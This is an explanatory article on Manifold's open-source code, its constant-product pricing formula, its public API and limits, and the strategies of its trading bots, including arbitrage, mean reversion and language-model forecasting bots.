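# Manifold Markets: open-source code, public API and trading bots

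## The platform, its public code and how it sets prices

A prediction market sells shares that pay out if a stated event happens, and a share's price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. Manifold, formerly Manifold Markets, is a website that hosts such markets. Austin Chen and the brothers James and Stephen Grugett founded it in December 2021. Its users write the questions themselves and bet mostly with play money called mana (written M or M$). The person who wrote a question usually also resolves it, which means deciding the outcome and so settling the bets. In Manifold's launch post of February 2022, the founders gave the example of a market on whether the question writer's date will go well. They conceded that a question writer could judge dishonestly and that traders would then have no recourse.

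Anyone can write a question on Manifold, so it has many markets. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) counted well over 2,000 there in August 2024, against 504 on Polymarket and 312 on Kalshi, where people bet real money. Manifold had around 10,000 active users when they began a trading experiment there in December 2023. At that time 100 mana cost $1. Users could not turn mana back into dollars, but they could donate it at the same rate to a charity, which Manifold paid in dollars. In April 2024 the company announced that it would cut the donation rate to a tenth of its value after a grace period. In the following week the value of donations to the most popular recipient, a GiveWell fund, rose more than 200-fold, which is fair evidence that some traders cared what their mana was worth.

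Manifold later introduced some markets in a second currency, which users could redeem for dollars one to one. In November 2026 the site still used play money, and new users started with 1,000 mana. By then it also had perpetual markets, which have no closing date and follow an outside price. Manifold's *Anthropic IPO Market Cap (MNX)*, for example, tracks a real-money futures contract on the valuation of the AI company Anthropic. The market's page links to that contract on MNX, a crypto exchange. BigGo Finance's *Crypto Exchange MNX Debuts 2027-Expiry Futures on OpenAI and Anthropic Valuations* (2026) reports that former Manifold executives built MNX.

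### The public code

Manifold opened its code in the spring of 2022. A snapshot of the repository from 27 April, Manifold (2022), shows that the team prepared by choosing the MIT licence on 2 April, expanding the introductory README file on 26 April and tightening its database access rules the next day. In the announcement, co-founder Austin Chen presented the step as a continuation of the company's openness about how it works, and looked forward to the features, bug fixes and new projects that readers would produce. He credited Marshall Polaris with leading the effort. Polaris had secured user data against attackers, extended the documentation for newcomers and prepared the company's procedures for more contributors.

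The MIT licence lets anyone use, change and sell the code, provided that copies keep the copyright notice. People who want their changes in Manifold's own version must also accept its contributor agreement, a contract about the rights in what they submit. A later version of the README, in which Manifold sets out this condition, describes four main folders:

- `web/` holds the website that runs in the user's browser.
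- `backend/` holds the programs that run on Google's cloud servers.
- `common/` is a library that the website and the servers share, and it contains most of the market mathematics.
- `docs/` holds the public documentation.

`common/` is the most useful part of the code for anyone writing a trading bot. It contains the calculation that turns a bet into shares and a new price, so a programmer can work out a bet's effect before placing it. The README is less reliable about the rest of the system. It describes Firestore, a Google database, as the store for all data, but the documentation for Manifold's API, which programs use to read data and place bets, refers to a table of transactions in Postgres, a different database.

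Evidence on recent development is limited. Exceeds AI, a service that automatically summarises programmers' work, lists changes by one Manifold developer, Ian Philips, in every month from December 2024 to March 2026. The changes include faster searches, new limits on anonymous requests and tools for moderators. This list shows that development continued, but not how much outsiders contribute.

Manifold also keeps control of much of the platform, even though the code is open. Anyone can start a second site from the repository, but it would begin without Manifold's users, balances or private data. Manifold runs the servers that hold the real accounts, and contributors who need access have to ask for it. The company also decides which code changes to accept. In the README, it asks for small changes and advises people to get in touch before attempting anything big. The code's licence does not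 cover the data. Under Manifold's terms, academic and personal projects may train AI models on data from the API, but commercial training requires a separate licence.

### From a bet to a price

Manifold's first markets used a pari-mutuel system, in which the winners divide the pool of bets among themselves. Traders do not know their payout in advance, since later bets on the same side dilute it. Manifold replaced this system for yes-or-no questions on 15 March 2022. Its *Guide to Market Types* credits the new design to a user named Pepe and to Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange. Under the new system, a YES share pays 1 mana if the event happens and a NO share pays 1 mana if it does not. The question's author can also resolve a market to a percentage. At 30%, a YES share pays 0.30 mana and a NO share pays 0.70. One YES share and one NO share are together worth 1 mana whatever the outcome.

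That identity is what allows a formula to act as the other side of every bet. An automated market maker, which is a program that always offers to trade at a price set by its own holdings, keeps a pool of y YES shares and n NO shares. In the simplest case it keeps the product y · n constant, and the price of a YES share is

n / (n + y).

When a trader spends x mana on YES, the program turns the money into x YES shares and x NO shares and puts them all in the pool. It then hands over q YES shares, where q is the number that brings the product back to its old value:

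(y + x − q)(n + x) = y · n, so q = x(n + x + y) / (n + x).

Suppose that the pool holds 1,000 shares of each kind. The product is 1,000,000 and the price is 50%. A trader who wants to raise the price to 55% must spend about 105.5 mana. With that money the pool grows to 1,105.5 shares of each kind. For the product to return to 1,000,000, the pool may keep only 904.5 YES shares, and the trader receives the other 201. The new price is 1,105.5 / (1,105.5 + 904.5), or 55%. On average the trader has paid 0.525 mana per share, more than the price before the bet and less than the price after it. (The sum leaves out fees. In 2022 the question's author received a commission on each bet, but the bets that Manifold's API documentation reproduces from August 2025 carry none.)

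The cost of moving the price climbs steeply towards the extremes. From the same starting pool, the formula gives these figures:

| Price moves from 50% to | Cost in mana | YES shares bought | Average price per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 105.5 | 201 | 0.525 |
| 75% | 732 | 1,155 | 0.634 |
| 90% | 2,000 | 2,667 | 0.750 |
| 95% | 3,359 | 4,130 | 0.813 |

The last five points, from 90% to 95%, cost about 1,359 mana, nearly thirteen times as much as the five points from 50% to 55%.

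Manifold's actual rule, Maniswap, is slightly more general. It holds y^p · n^(1−p) constant, where p is a number between 0 and 1, and the price becomes

pn / (pn + (1 − p)y).

At p = 0.5, this is the same as the simple rule. Other values of p let an author open a market away from 50% without leaving shares out of the pool. Under the simple rule, an author with 100 mana who wants to open at 33% can put in 100 YES shares but only 50 NO shares, with 50 NO shares left over. With p at 0.33, all 200 shares go into the pool and the market still opens at 33%.

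### Liquidity and limit orders

Liquidity is the amount that people can bet before the price moves by a given distance, and under this formula it grows in proportion to the pool. With 10,000 shares of each kind in the pool, a bet of 1,055 mana moves the price from 50% to 55%. A new yes-or-no market has far less liquidity. Creating one costs 50 mana, and according to Manifold's *What is the liquidity pool?*, all of that goes into the pool. If the market opens at 50%, a bet of about 5.3 mana moves it to 55%.

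Users can add mana to a pool, but they can expect to lose some of it. Once traders have moved the 1,000-share pool to 90%, it is worth 600 mana at the new price, down from 1,000 at the start. If 90% is the right probability, the 400 mana difference is the expected profit of the traders who moved the price. In this sense liquidity subsidizes information, and bots compete with other traders for the subsidy.

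Heavy past trading does not make a pool deep. Manifold explains in *Does a market's liquidity increase as more people trade?* that earlier buyers of YES and NO have been matched with each other and their shares are locked in. A new bet has to be filled by either the formula or an open limit order.

A limit order is an offer to bet only at a stated probability or better. Manifold's documentation gives the example of a 10-mana bet on YES at 40% in a market that stands at 50%. The order waits until the price falls to 40% and somebody bets 15 mana on NO. Each pair of YES and NO shares pays out 1 mana, so 10 mana buys 25 YES shares at 0.40 mana each, and the 25 opposing NO shares cost 0.60 each. A YES limit order set above the current price trades immediately against the pool and any waiting orders, up to its limit, and any remainder stays open.

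Waiting orders can therefore add a lot of depth at one price. Suppose somebody in the 1,000-share market has offered 90 mana for NO at 55%, which is enough for 200 NO shares at 0.45 each. A buyer of YES who starts at 50% spends 105.5 mana to reach 55%, and must then spend another 110 mana filling the waiting order before the price can rise further.

### Markets with several answers

In a multiple-choice market, each answer has its own pool of YES and NO shares, and p stays at 0.5 in all of them. As a result, people who add liquidity late can lose part of its value. The Manifold user Eliza (2025), in *Manifold should do anything other than throwing away excess shares*, worked through a market with three answers at 80%, 10% and 10%. A subsidy of 1,000 mana raised the value of the pools by only 377 mana, because the software discarded 778 YES shares of the leading answer, worth 623 mana. In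 a yes-or-no market, the software would have adjusted p and used the shares. Eliza had asked for a variable p in multiple-choice markets "for years", without result. Although the flaw was visible in the public code, users depended on the company to fix it.

Separate pools create another difficulty when only one answer can win. The prices should add up to 100%, but a bet on one answer changes only that answer's price. If three answers are priced at 40%, 35% and 29%, the total is 104%, and one NO share in each costs 0.60 + 0.65 + 0.71 = 1.96 mana. Two of the three answers must lose, so the set pays 2 mana and the buyer makes 0.04 mana without risk. This trade is called arbitrage, and a bot could watch for such gaps and make it repeatedly.

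When a question's author specifies that the answers must sum to 100%, Manifold's software makes balancing trades as part of each bet to keep the total there. In an example from the API documentation, a bettor spends 100 mana on equal numbers of shares in three answers, each of which stands at 25.7%. A third of the money goes to each answer and buys 110.3 shares at an average of 0.302 mana. Under the constant-product rule, purchases of that size would raise each answer to about 35%, and these three alone would exceed 100%. The balancing trades bring them down to 27.2%. The record also shows another 15.6 shares of each answer at no charge, for a total of 125.9 shares per answer.

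Those free shares appear to be the arbitrage profit, which goes to the bettor rather than to the fastest bot. The overall price supports this reading. The bettor paid 100 mana for 125.9 sets of three shares, or 0.794 mana per set, and a set pays 1 mana if any of the three answers wins. The three answers' combined probability was 77.1% before the bet and 81.6% after it, so the price per set fell between the two, as it would in an ordinary yes-or-no market.

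A commenter on *Designing prediction markets*, a post on the forum LessWrong, initially disliked Manifold's automatic arbitrage and favoured a single pool for all answers, but ran into problems with that approach and came to favour Manifold's design.

The balancing works only within a single market, and only if the market's author has chosen it. In Manifold's "set" markets, several answers can be true at once and each price moves independently. Two users can also create separate markets for nearly the same question, and the formula doesn't link their prices. Any trader, human or bot, who notices a gap between those prices can trade on it.

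## What the public API lets a program do

Manifold released its public API (application programming interface) on 17 February 2022. The first version had three endpoints (web addresses that each do one job), and all three only read markets. Manifold added endpoints for writing to the site in June 2022, according to the changelog in its documentation. In February 2026 the documentation still described the API as an alpha version that might change or break at any time.

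### One order from start to finish

Suppose that a programmer wants to buy YES shares in a market that stands at 50%, but only at 40% or less.

A program can find a market by keyword or by the last part of its web address, without a password or key. The reply includes the market's ID, its current price, the shares in its pool and the constant p from the pricing formula. If no limit orders are waiting, a program can use these to calculate how far a bet would move the price. Another endpoint returns the prices of up to 100 markets at once, at most a second out of date. A program can also read other users' bets, positions and portfolio histories without a key. Manifold removed user IDs from the bet records two days after the API's release, but the 2026 documentation shows them again.

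Betting requires a key, which the user generates on their profile page and the program sends with each request. An account can have only one key at a time, so generating a new one cancels the old one. The documentation doesn't mention keys with limited permissions, so a key that lets a program bet presumably also lets it send the account's mana to other users. *Create The World's Simplest Trading Bot, For Free!* (2024), an unofficial guide for beginners, tells readers to open a separate account for their bot. A separate account also limits how much a faulty program can lose.

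The program can simulate a bet by adding the setting `dryRun` to its request. The server then returns the simulated result without placing the bet. Manifold added this setting to its documentation between December 2023 and December 2024. The simulation is accurate only at the moment it runs, because another trader can move the price before the real bet arrives. A limit order protects the program against that.

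The program now sends its limit order for 10 mana on YES at 40%. Once the price falls to 40%, it takes 15 mana of bets on NO to fill the whole order, as in the documentation's example. If the pool holds 1,000 shares of each kind and no other orders are waiting, traders must first spend about 225 mana on NO to lower the price to 40%. In a new market with 50 shares of each kind, about 11 mana is enough.

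An order can also fill in pieces. If the next trader spends only 6 mana on NO at 40%, they get 10 NO shares and the program gets 10 YES shares for 4 mana. The program's other 6 mana remain on offer. The API's record of an order therefore has separate fields for the original amount and the amount filled so far. In one record that Manifold reproduces, a user offered 100 mana at 50%. About 15.6 mana had bought 31.2 shares, and the rest was still on offer.

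Limit prices must be whole percentage points from 1% to 99%, although the market price can take any value in between. This matters little near 50% but is a real restriction near the extremes. For example, a program cannot post a limit order between 1% and 2%, even though the second probability is twice the first.

To follow the market, the program opens a websocket, a connection that stays open so the server can send updates as they happen. It can subscribe to new bets in one market or to `global/new-bet`, which covers the whole site. Other subscriptions cover new markets, comments, added liquidity and changes to limit orders. The program has to send a short signal every 30 to 60 seconds, because the server closes the connection after 60 seconds without one. If that happens, the program can reconnect and request all bets placed since the last one it received from the ordinary endpoint.

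A program can cancel the unfilled part of an order by sending the order's ID to the cancellation endpoint. It can also set an expiry time when it places the order.

### Running a market by program

A single program can create a market, bet in it and decide its outcome without a person checking any of these steps. Creating a yes-or-no market costs 50 mana, a numeric market costs 250, and a multiple-choice market costs 25 for each answer. For a yes-or-no market, the program supplies a question and an opening probability, and the market closes after seven days unless the program sets another date. The program can later resolve the market to YES, NO or a percentage, or cancel it. It can also add liquidity, sell shares and post comments, which cost 1 mana each.

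ManifoldMarketManager, a Python script and library, automates some of this work. *Tools and market management for manifold.markets*, a page on PyPI (the main public directory of Python packages), lists ideas for markets, including some on film revenues and on whether programmers will accept proposed changes to Python or to Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform. A program would create a market for each proposal and resolve it some time after its discussion closed.

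The developer also considered resolving these markets to their own final price, rounded to YES or NO. That would be easy to program but would give traders a reason to manipulate the price, since anyone who held it above 50% at the end would win regardless of what had happened to the proposal. The list suggests that the price would be better used to check the program's work. If the program found that a proposal had been accepted while the market price was close to zero, it would flag the case.

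### Limits, fees and data terms

Manifold has changed its rules for programs several times. An early version of the documentation, from around 2022, goes straight from general notes to the endpoints, where later versions set out limits and fees. Three later versions contain these rules:

| Version | Limit on use | Fee per trade |
|---|---|---|
| About August 2023 | Under 10 bets a minute on average and under 100 reads a second | 0.25 mana |
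| December 2024 | 1,000 requests a minute from one internet (IP) address | 0.25 mana |
| February 2026 | 500 requests a minute from one internet (IP) address | None listed |

In the 2023 version, Manifold asked users to keep within the limits. The change to 1,000 requests a minute let bots place many more bets but read data less often, because the earlier limit of 100 reads a second had allowed 6,000 a minute.

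The trade fee of 0.25 mana applied to every bet, sale or limit order made through the API, and to every trade by an account marked as a bot. It was a small share of a large bet but a quarter of a 1-mana bet. Manifold charged the fee when a program placed a limit order, even if nobody ever matched it. A program that replaced one order every minute would have paid 360 mana a day, more than a third of a new user's starting balance.

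The fee also made small price gaps unprofitable. If two markets on the same event stand at 50% and 52%, a YES share in the first and a NO share in the second cost 0.98 mana together and pay 1 mana, for a profit of 0.02. The two bets cost 0.50 mana in fees, so a program had to buy 25 such pairs to break even, even if its own purchases did not move the prices.

By February 2026, the only fee on Manifold's list was 1 mana for comments. The evidence that Manifold dropped the trade fee is its absence from that list. Bet records cannot confirm the change. In the 2024 version, Manifold warned of a bug that could make the server report no fee on a bet when it had charged one.

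Manifold's documentation gives no reasons for these changes. Its changelog ends in October 2024 and mentions neither the limits nor the fee.

In a discussion on Manifold about sports questions, one user proposed letting a question's author bar bots from taking, which means trading immediately against the formula or a waiting order. Bots would then have a reason to post limit orders that other people could accept. Another user preferred to keep the existing rules, suspecting that sports markets suited to bots had also encouraged related questions that bots could not dominate. The settings for a new market in the February 2026 documentation do not include an option to bar bots from taking.

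The terms for data have become stricter. In 2023 and 2024 Manifold invited people to use the API for "any purpose you'd like". The 2026 terms still expressly permit bots and automated trading. However, they forbid collecting data from the site except through the API, and they require a licence for commercial AI training. Manifold also reserves the right to suspend access for abuse or excessive use.

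Manifold's API documentation used to link to bulk downloads of the whole trading history, which let programmers test a strategy on past trades before risking any mana. The August 2023 files held 10 megabytes of markets and 436 megabytes of bets, and Manifold updated them in July 2024. The 2026 documentation refers readers to a separate page for bulk downloads and commercial licences.

### Libraries and other tools

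Most programmers do not need to write web requests themselves, because users have published client libraries that turn each endpoint into a function. Luczkow's (2022) Python library, manifoldpy, can place bets, resolve markets and measure how accurate Manifold's prices have been, for example with the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. pkg.go.dev's *mango* describes a Go client that covers every documented endpoint and has a function for the Kelly formula, which sets the size of a bet from the bettor's probability and the possible payout. *Awesome Manifold*, a list of community projects, includes a client for TypeScript and JavaScript, a feed of new markets and a simple trading bot.

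These tools depend on people who maintain them in their spare time, and some have been hard to install. piwheels' *autofold* (2023) lists two releases of AutoFold, another Python library, both dated 23 September 2023 and since withdrawn. Six months later, *Create The World's Simplest Trading Bot, For Free!* still used AutoFold, but with instructions to install it directly from its code repository.

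Experienced users also knew about features that the documentation left out. Some read Manifold's data directly from Supabase, the service that hosted its database, to avoid the API's delay. *More bots, better predictions!*, a proposal on the funding site Manifund, argued that this put new traders at a disadvantage. The computer science student who wrote it, called nikki, planned to document the hidden features, update the client libraries and write a beginners' guide.

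Manifold's staff liked the idea, and co-founder Austin Chen offered $200 towards it. Sinclair, a staff member, thought the API would stay good only if the community took charge of it, because Manifold's team did not do this kind of work well. But nikki soon dropped the first part of the project because Sinclair was already making major changes to the API. When six evaluators valued the project's results that December, four of them put the value at zero, and two said they had seen no output yet. Nikki later reported having little time for the project. *Create The World's Simplest Trading Bot, For Free!* closely matches the planned guide, though it does not name the project. It mentions Supabase as theoretically the fastest way to read data, but warns that users may not bet through Supabase.

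Newer tools connect the API to AI systems. *ManifoldBot*, a Python package on PyPI, gets a probability from one of OpenAI's GPT models and bets when the market price is far enough from it. Once the user supplies a Manifold key and an OpenAI key, a single command starts trading across all markets. Version 0.2.9 dates from November 2025 (PyPI, 2025). The website skills.sh has instructions for AI assistants on using the API, including how to get a key and the limit of 500 requests a minute. For people who only want the data, Bruin's *Manifold* describes a connector that needs no key and copies markets, bets and comments into a database.

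### Research with the data

The open records are also useful to people who don't bet. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Crowds Believe in You*, used these records to test whether traders are realistic about other people's goals. On 22 and 23 October 2026, they fetched the full list of 194,347 markets available through the API. The API returns up to 1,000 markets per request, so fetching the list takes 195 requests, less than half the number allowed per minute.

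From this list they took 6,150 markets in which 1,660 users asked about their own futures, such as whether they would finish a draft by Friday, and compared them with markets about outside events. The final prices of the personal markets implied that 49.4% would resolve to YES, but only 45.0% did. The gap was 0.9 points in markets about outside events created by users who never asked about themselves. Traders were therefore too optimistic about other people's plans, although part of the difference came from the size, duration and timing of the markets. The difference shrank to 2.2 points among markets at the same price level.

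The API records orders, which may fill hours after the user places them or fill in part before the user cancels them. Chen and colleagues found that 17% of all purchases came from orders that users later cancelled, so an analyst who discards cancelled orders loses about a sixth of the buying. When they rebuilt prices from all orders, the last price matched Manifold's own figure in 99.4% of markets, compared with 91.9% when they used only completely filled orders.

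The records also show which orders came through the API. Excluding purchases by the question's author, programs made an average of 20% of purchases in the personal markets and 17% to 18% in the markets about outside events.

In *Learning Social Influence with Unobserved Attention*, Thompson, Tian and colleagues (2026) used Manifold data to study how people change their opinions when they see those of others. They tested a model in which a person notices one other person at a time and may ignore what they see, whereas many models assume that a person responds to the average view of everyone around them. One of their 11 source datasets came from Manifold and contained 14,277 changes of opinion. They treated the probability implied by a trade as the trader's opinion, and linked traders who had replied to each other's comments.

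Including attention in the model improved predictions on 14 of the 15 datasets and subsets analysed. On the Manifold data, however, assuming that traders notice one person at a time contributed only 0.5% of the model's total improvement over a random baseline. Trades are also an imperfect measure of opinion, because a trader may stop buying when their mana runs out, or sell shares to free up mana for another market.

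## How the trading bots decide what to bet

A bot profits only when it buys shares for less than they turn out to be worth, so it needs a way to spot wrong prices. Most bots have done this without forecasting. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 2/19/24* (2024), a column about prediction markets, reported that many bots on Manifold made a lot of money and that most of them were "boring". They bought once a price fell low enough, or traded between markets on nearly the same question. Most of the information about particular bots comes from users, some of whom ran rival bots and kept their own methods secret.

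### Arbitrage between duplicate markets

An arbitrage bot looks for two markets on the same event with different prices, then buys YES in the cheaper one and NO in the more expensive one. In an example from Manifold users, the markets are at 40% and 50%, and the bot would make a profit of 10 mana on 90 spent. This calculation doesn't include the effect of the purchases on the prices, which is large in a small market.

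Suppose two markets have equally deep pools, with y · n = 1,000,000 in each, and stand at 50% and 60%. The bot spends 106.7 mana on YES in the first market and gets 203.1 shares. It spends 87.1 mana on NO in the second and gets 205.2 shares. Both prices are now near 55%. The bot has paid 193.8 mana and will receive at least 203.1, for a profit of at least 9.3. At the opening prices, 203 pairs of shares would have earned about 20 mana, so the bot lost about half of the possible gain by moving the prices. With Manifold's former fee of 0.25 mana per trade, the profit would be at least 8.8 mana.

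The bot needs to buy roughly equal numbers of shares on the two sides, rather than spend equal amounts. The sample bot in *Create The World's Simplest Trading Bot, For Free!*, which the guide calls "pretty dumb", bets 10 mana on each side whenever two prices differ by more than 2 points. In the markets above, that buys 19.9 YES shares and 24.8 NO shares. If the event happens, the bot gets back 19.9 of its 20 mana, a loss even before fees.

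A greater danger is that two people resolve the two markets, and they may disagree. The four possible results of the larger trade, after fees, are:

| First market (bot holds YES) | Second market (bot holds NO) | Payout in mana | Profit in mana |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | YES | 203.1 | 8.8 |
| NO | NO | 205.2 | 10.9 |
| YES | NO | 408.3 | 214.0 |
| NO | YES | 0 | −194.3 |

One result like that in the last row cancels the profit from about 20 successful trades, and it is more likely than the windfall in the row above. Suppose two markets ask whether a company will release a product by June, but only the second counts a limited test release. The first is less likely to resolve YES, so its YES price should be lower, and the 10-point gap may simply be the probability of a test release. A bot that compares only the prices will buy YES in the first market and NO in the second, and it will lose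 both bets if there is only a test release.

Finding true duplicates therefore takes human judgement. In May 2023 a user called Mira used a Manifold market, *Investment Round*, to try to raise 100,000 mana for an arbitrage bot whose investors would supply it by tagging matching questions. The bot's account recorded 210,500 mana of investments, but Mira cancelled the plan and returned the money. Mira no longer needed other people's mana, and rival arbitrage bots had become "somewhat harder to steal profits from than a month ago". Traders had evidently been making money from those bots.

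Speed matters too, because after a bot buys in the first market, a rival may trade in the second before it does, leaving the bot with an ordinary one-sided bet. When a user offered 1,100 mana for an open-source arbitrage bot, one programmer described a nearly finished version that accounted for fees, waiting orders and liquidity, but not for delays. The programmer wanted 25,000 mana to publish it.

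Bots can also trade between questions that are related but not identical. In *Arb bots for confident markets*, a Manifold user who offered rewards for such bots gave the example of a market on how many of 13 close US states would vote Democratic. The average number implied by that market should equal the sum of the 13 states' separate probabilities. If it doesn't, at least one price is wrong.

### Betting against sudden price moves

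A mean-reversion bot tracks a market's recent prices and, when the price jumps, bets that it will move part of the way back. This can work on Manifold because one careless bet can move a small market a long way. *Move the Market Safely in 3 Simple Steps*, a newsletter for Manifold users, describes how the journalists Kevin Roose and Casey Newton bet 100 mana on NO in a new market during a podcast and pushed the price from 50% to about 10%. The price was later 70%.

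*Create The World's Simplest Trading Bot, For Free!* describes an old, open-source version of the bot Botlab as mostly a mean-reversion bot, and NiciusBot as similar. NiciusBot's owner claimed in its code repository, *ManifoldTradingBot*, that the bot consistently ranked in the top five of Manifold's bot leagues. A league rank does not show how much mana the bot made.

The strategy loses when the price has jumped for a good reason, and a bot that uses only prices cannot tell when that has happened. Suppose somebody moves the 1,000-share market from 50% to 75%, and a bot spends 239 mana on 746 NO shares, which brings the price down to 60%. If the right probability is still 50%, the bot's expected profit is 134 mana. If the jump reflected real news, its expected loss is 53 mana when the right probability is 75% and 165 mana when it is 90%.

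By March 2024, Botlab was using a different signal and betting against new and unprofitable users. The reasoning is similar, since a price move by someone with a poor record is more likely to be a mistake. The risk is that a newcomer may know something, for example because they are a friend of the person the question is about.

Manifold's own sample bot, *market maker*, also profits when prices swing back, but it posts its offers in advance. It calculates a moving average of the price, weighted toward recent prices, and a measure of how much the price varies. It then places limit orders above and below the current price. For example, it might offer to buy YES at 45% and NO at 55%. If other traders fill both orders, the bot pays 0.90 mana for a pair of shares worth 1 mana. If the price falls to 20% and stays there, only the YES order fills, and the bot is left with shares worth less than half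 what it paid.

### Following bookmakers and other traders

Yuna, a bot that traded on sports questions, took live odds from bookmakers. A bot has to convert such odds to probabilities before it can compare them with a Manifold price. If a bookmaker pays 1.80 times the stake on one tennis player and 2.10 times on the other, the implied probabilities are 55.6% and 47.6%. They add up to 103.2% because the bookmaker has built in a margin. Scaling them to total 100% gives 53.8% and 46.2%. If Manifold's price for the first player is still 45%, a bot can buy YES.

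The bot only needs a faster connection than the people it trades against; it doesn't have to predict tennis results itself. Some users tried to compete, and one described in a Manifold discussion how they compared video streams and data feeds to find the fastest and kept a finger on the bet button. A bot like Yuna loses to anyone who sees a goal before its odds change. Another user noted that bookmakers can suspend betting at turning points, which would leave a bot with old odds.

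The same risk makes it hard for a sports bot to profit from limit orders left open. Yuna placed bets that filled immediately, although its operator wanted Manifold to encourage bots to post open orders instead. A user suggested requiring sports bots to leave their orders open for three to five minutes, but the operator replied that anything over a second would be unprofitable during a live match. A YES order at 99% earns only about 1% if the score doesn't change, but it can become a total loss if the other team scores just before the final whistle.

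The people most eager to accept a waiting offer are often those who know it is out of date, a problem economists call adverse selection. *The Yunaplan for Liquidity*, a Manifold proposal that grew out of talks with Yuna's operator, cited this problem. The plan was to turn each ordinary bet into a limit order that would sit about 5 points from the current price and expire after one to five seconds. Bots would then have time to examine the order and decide whether to fill it, without leaving their own offers waiting.

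Ithaca, another bot active in early 2024, copied other users' trades. *Create The World's Simplest Trading Bot, For Free!* adds that it took existing offers and that nothing else was known about it. A copying bot gets a worse price than the trader it copies, because the copied trade has already moved the market. Suppose that a skilled trader correctly judges an event to be 55% likely and moves the 1,000-share market from 50% to 55%. That trader pays 0.525 mana per share and can expect to gain about 5 mana. A bot that follows with 100 mana pays 0.571 per share and can expect to lose about 4. The bot makes money only when the original trader has stopped well short of the right price, for example because they had little mana left.

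### Manifold's own bot

Manifold also ran its own trading bot, called acc. The descriptions of how it chose its bets come from users, not from the company. *Create The World's Simplest Trading Bot, For Free!* reports that acc responded faster than other general-purpose bots. According to *Move the Market Safely in 3 Simple Steps*, acc might immediately buy against a user's bet, so the newsletter recommended using limit orders to get a slightly better price from it.

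*Prediction Market Thoughts part 3* (2025), a user's essay on the site, says that the house bot once traded on calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. A calibration bot looks for groups of prices that are regularly too high or too low and bets against them. It can do this for the whole site, one topic or one user's trades, and the essay seems to mean that acc singled out weak users. The author found this ironic, since taking mana from newcomers is a poor way to keep them interested. Like Botlab, such a bot would lose when a bettor with a bad record was right.

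Yuna's operator complained that Manifold was collecting mispriced questions that people would have enjoyed finding. The operator conceded that acc might be justified as a "mana-sink", a way to take play money out of circulation, but was guessing at Manifold's motive.

### Bots that ask a language model

Users began connecting language models to Manifold early. Ecosyste.ms' *nevbot* lists a bot from March 2023, adapted from Manifold's market-making program, that gets answers from OpenAI. Its owner last changed the code the day after creating it.

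ManifoldBot, the package on PyPI that trades on a GPT model's estimates, shows how a later LLM bot works. It bets only if the model's probability is at least 5 points from the market price and the confidence attached to it is at least 60%. It then chooses the size of the bet with the Kelly formula. If the price is m and the bot's probability p is higher, the formula stakes this share of the bot's mana on YES:

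(p − m) / (1 − m).

A bot with 1,000 mana would stake 100 if the price were 50% and its estimate were 55%. But in the 1,000-share market, that bet would push the price almost to 55%. Allowing for this roughly halves the best stake, to about 51 mana. ManifoldBot makes a similar adjustment and bets only a fraction of the result, which limits its losses if the model's estimate is wrong.

*ManifoldBot Functionality Specification*, a plan for the package, describes more sources of information. In its examples, the bot checks news feeds every 5 minutes and company filings every 15, and holds at most 50 mana in a market. At that pace, faster traders would often move the price before the bot could bet. One planned example is modeled on an earlier bot that watched Chinese regulators for news about a single lithium mine, a topic on which fewer traders might compete. Neither the plan nor the package's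 page reports any trading results.

### Early tests on Manifold

In early 2024 Manifold hosted a Humans vs. Bots tournament with 250,000 mana in prizes. When Astral Codex Ten looked at the interim standings that February, all the listed bots seemed to be making small profits, and a GPT-based bot was leading.

One entrant, Nermit, used a system from FutureSearch, a company founded by former staff of the forecasting site Metaculus. The system copied a method common among very accurate human forecasters. It first looked for similar past events and estimated how often they had turned out a certain way, which is called the base rate. It then searched for recent news, considered whether the news made the event more or less likely, and combined everything into one probability.

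The columnist tried the system on four questions and found its answers mostly plausible but some of its reasoning poor. It gave a 35% chance that Próspera, a special economic zone in Honduras, would have 10,000 residents by 2026, where the columnist would have said about 5%. One of its base rates was that 55% of zones with significant foreign investment had reached that size after seven years. The system had not first looked up Próspera's population, which the columnist guessed was about 400. When FutureSearch asked it for the number of residents instead, it gave a sensible estimate of 600.

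The system could also reach a reasonable answer through bad reasoning. It gave Nikki Haley a 10% chance of winning the 2028 presidential election, but one of the base rates it used was her 71% win rate in past elections, mostly in South Carolina. It also seemed to mistake news about the 2024 race for news about 2028.

FutureSearch's own figures suggested that its system beat most human forecasters, but the company called them very preliminary. It had only 55 suitable questions, and it scored the answers before the events had happened by treating the crowd's current forecast as the true probability. No forecaster can beat the crowd on such a test. At best, the results show that the system's forecasts were closer to the crowd's than a typical person's were, which does not help a bot that has to find mistakes in the crowd's price.

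The Motley Bot Challenge, which the user CDBiddulph ran on Manifold, scored bots on actual outcomes. On 1 December 2024, CDBiddulph listed 1,000 random yes-or-no markets due to close around the end of the year. A bot could bet 1 mana on YES or NO in each, or skip it. After duplicates and markets it could not trade in were removed, CDBiddulph's own bot, which used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, bet in 913 markets and lost 24 mana.

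The loss was small enough that it could have been bad luck. Over 913 even-money bets, chance alone typically moves the total by about 30 mana, and long shots move it more. One successful bet on a California earthquake earned the bot 34 mana.

The bot did not see the market price when it made its estimates, which were often too cautious. One market stood at 97%, but the bot estimated 88% and therefore bet on NO. A NO share cost about 0.03 mana, so by the bot's estimate each mana it bet would return 4 on average. The market resolved to YES. In its written reasoning, the model had considered the question's full five months instead of the few weeks left.

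A much simpler rule handles the passing of time better. *Prediction Market Thoughts part 3* proposes a bot that looks for questions of the form "Will X happen by this date?" and lowers the price as time passes without X. If X is equally likely at any moment and the price was p, the right price once only a fraction r of the time remains is

1 − (1 − p)^r.

If an event has the same chance of happening each day, a market on whether it will happen by a deadline should fall from 30% with 100 days left to about 16% after 50 days without the event. If nobody has traded in the meantime, the price is still 30%, nearly twice what it should be, and a bot can buy NO. This rule fails when the event depends on a fixed date, such as a vote on the last day.

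### Forecasting skill and trading profit

Good forecasts alone do not make a bot profitable. Suppose two bots correctly estimate 55% in the 1,000-share market at 50%. The first to arrive moves the price to 55% and has an expected profit of about 5 mana, which leaves nothing for the second to earn. Yuna and the arbitrage bots could profit without making any forecasts. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the classical result that accuracy and trading profit are equivalent holds only for a specific design of automated market maker.

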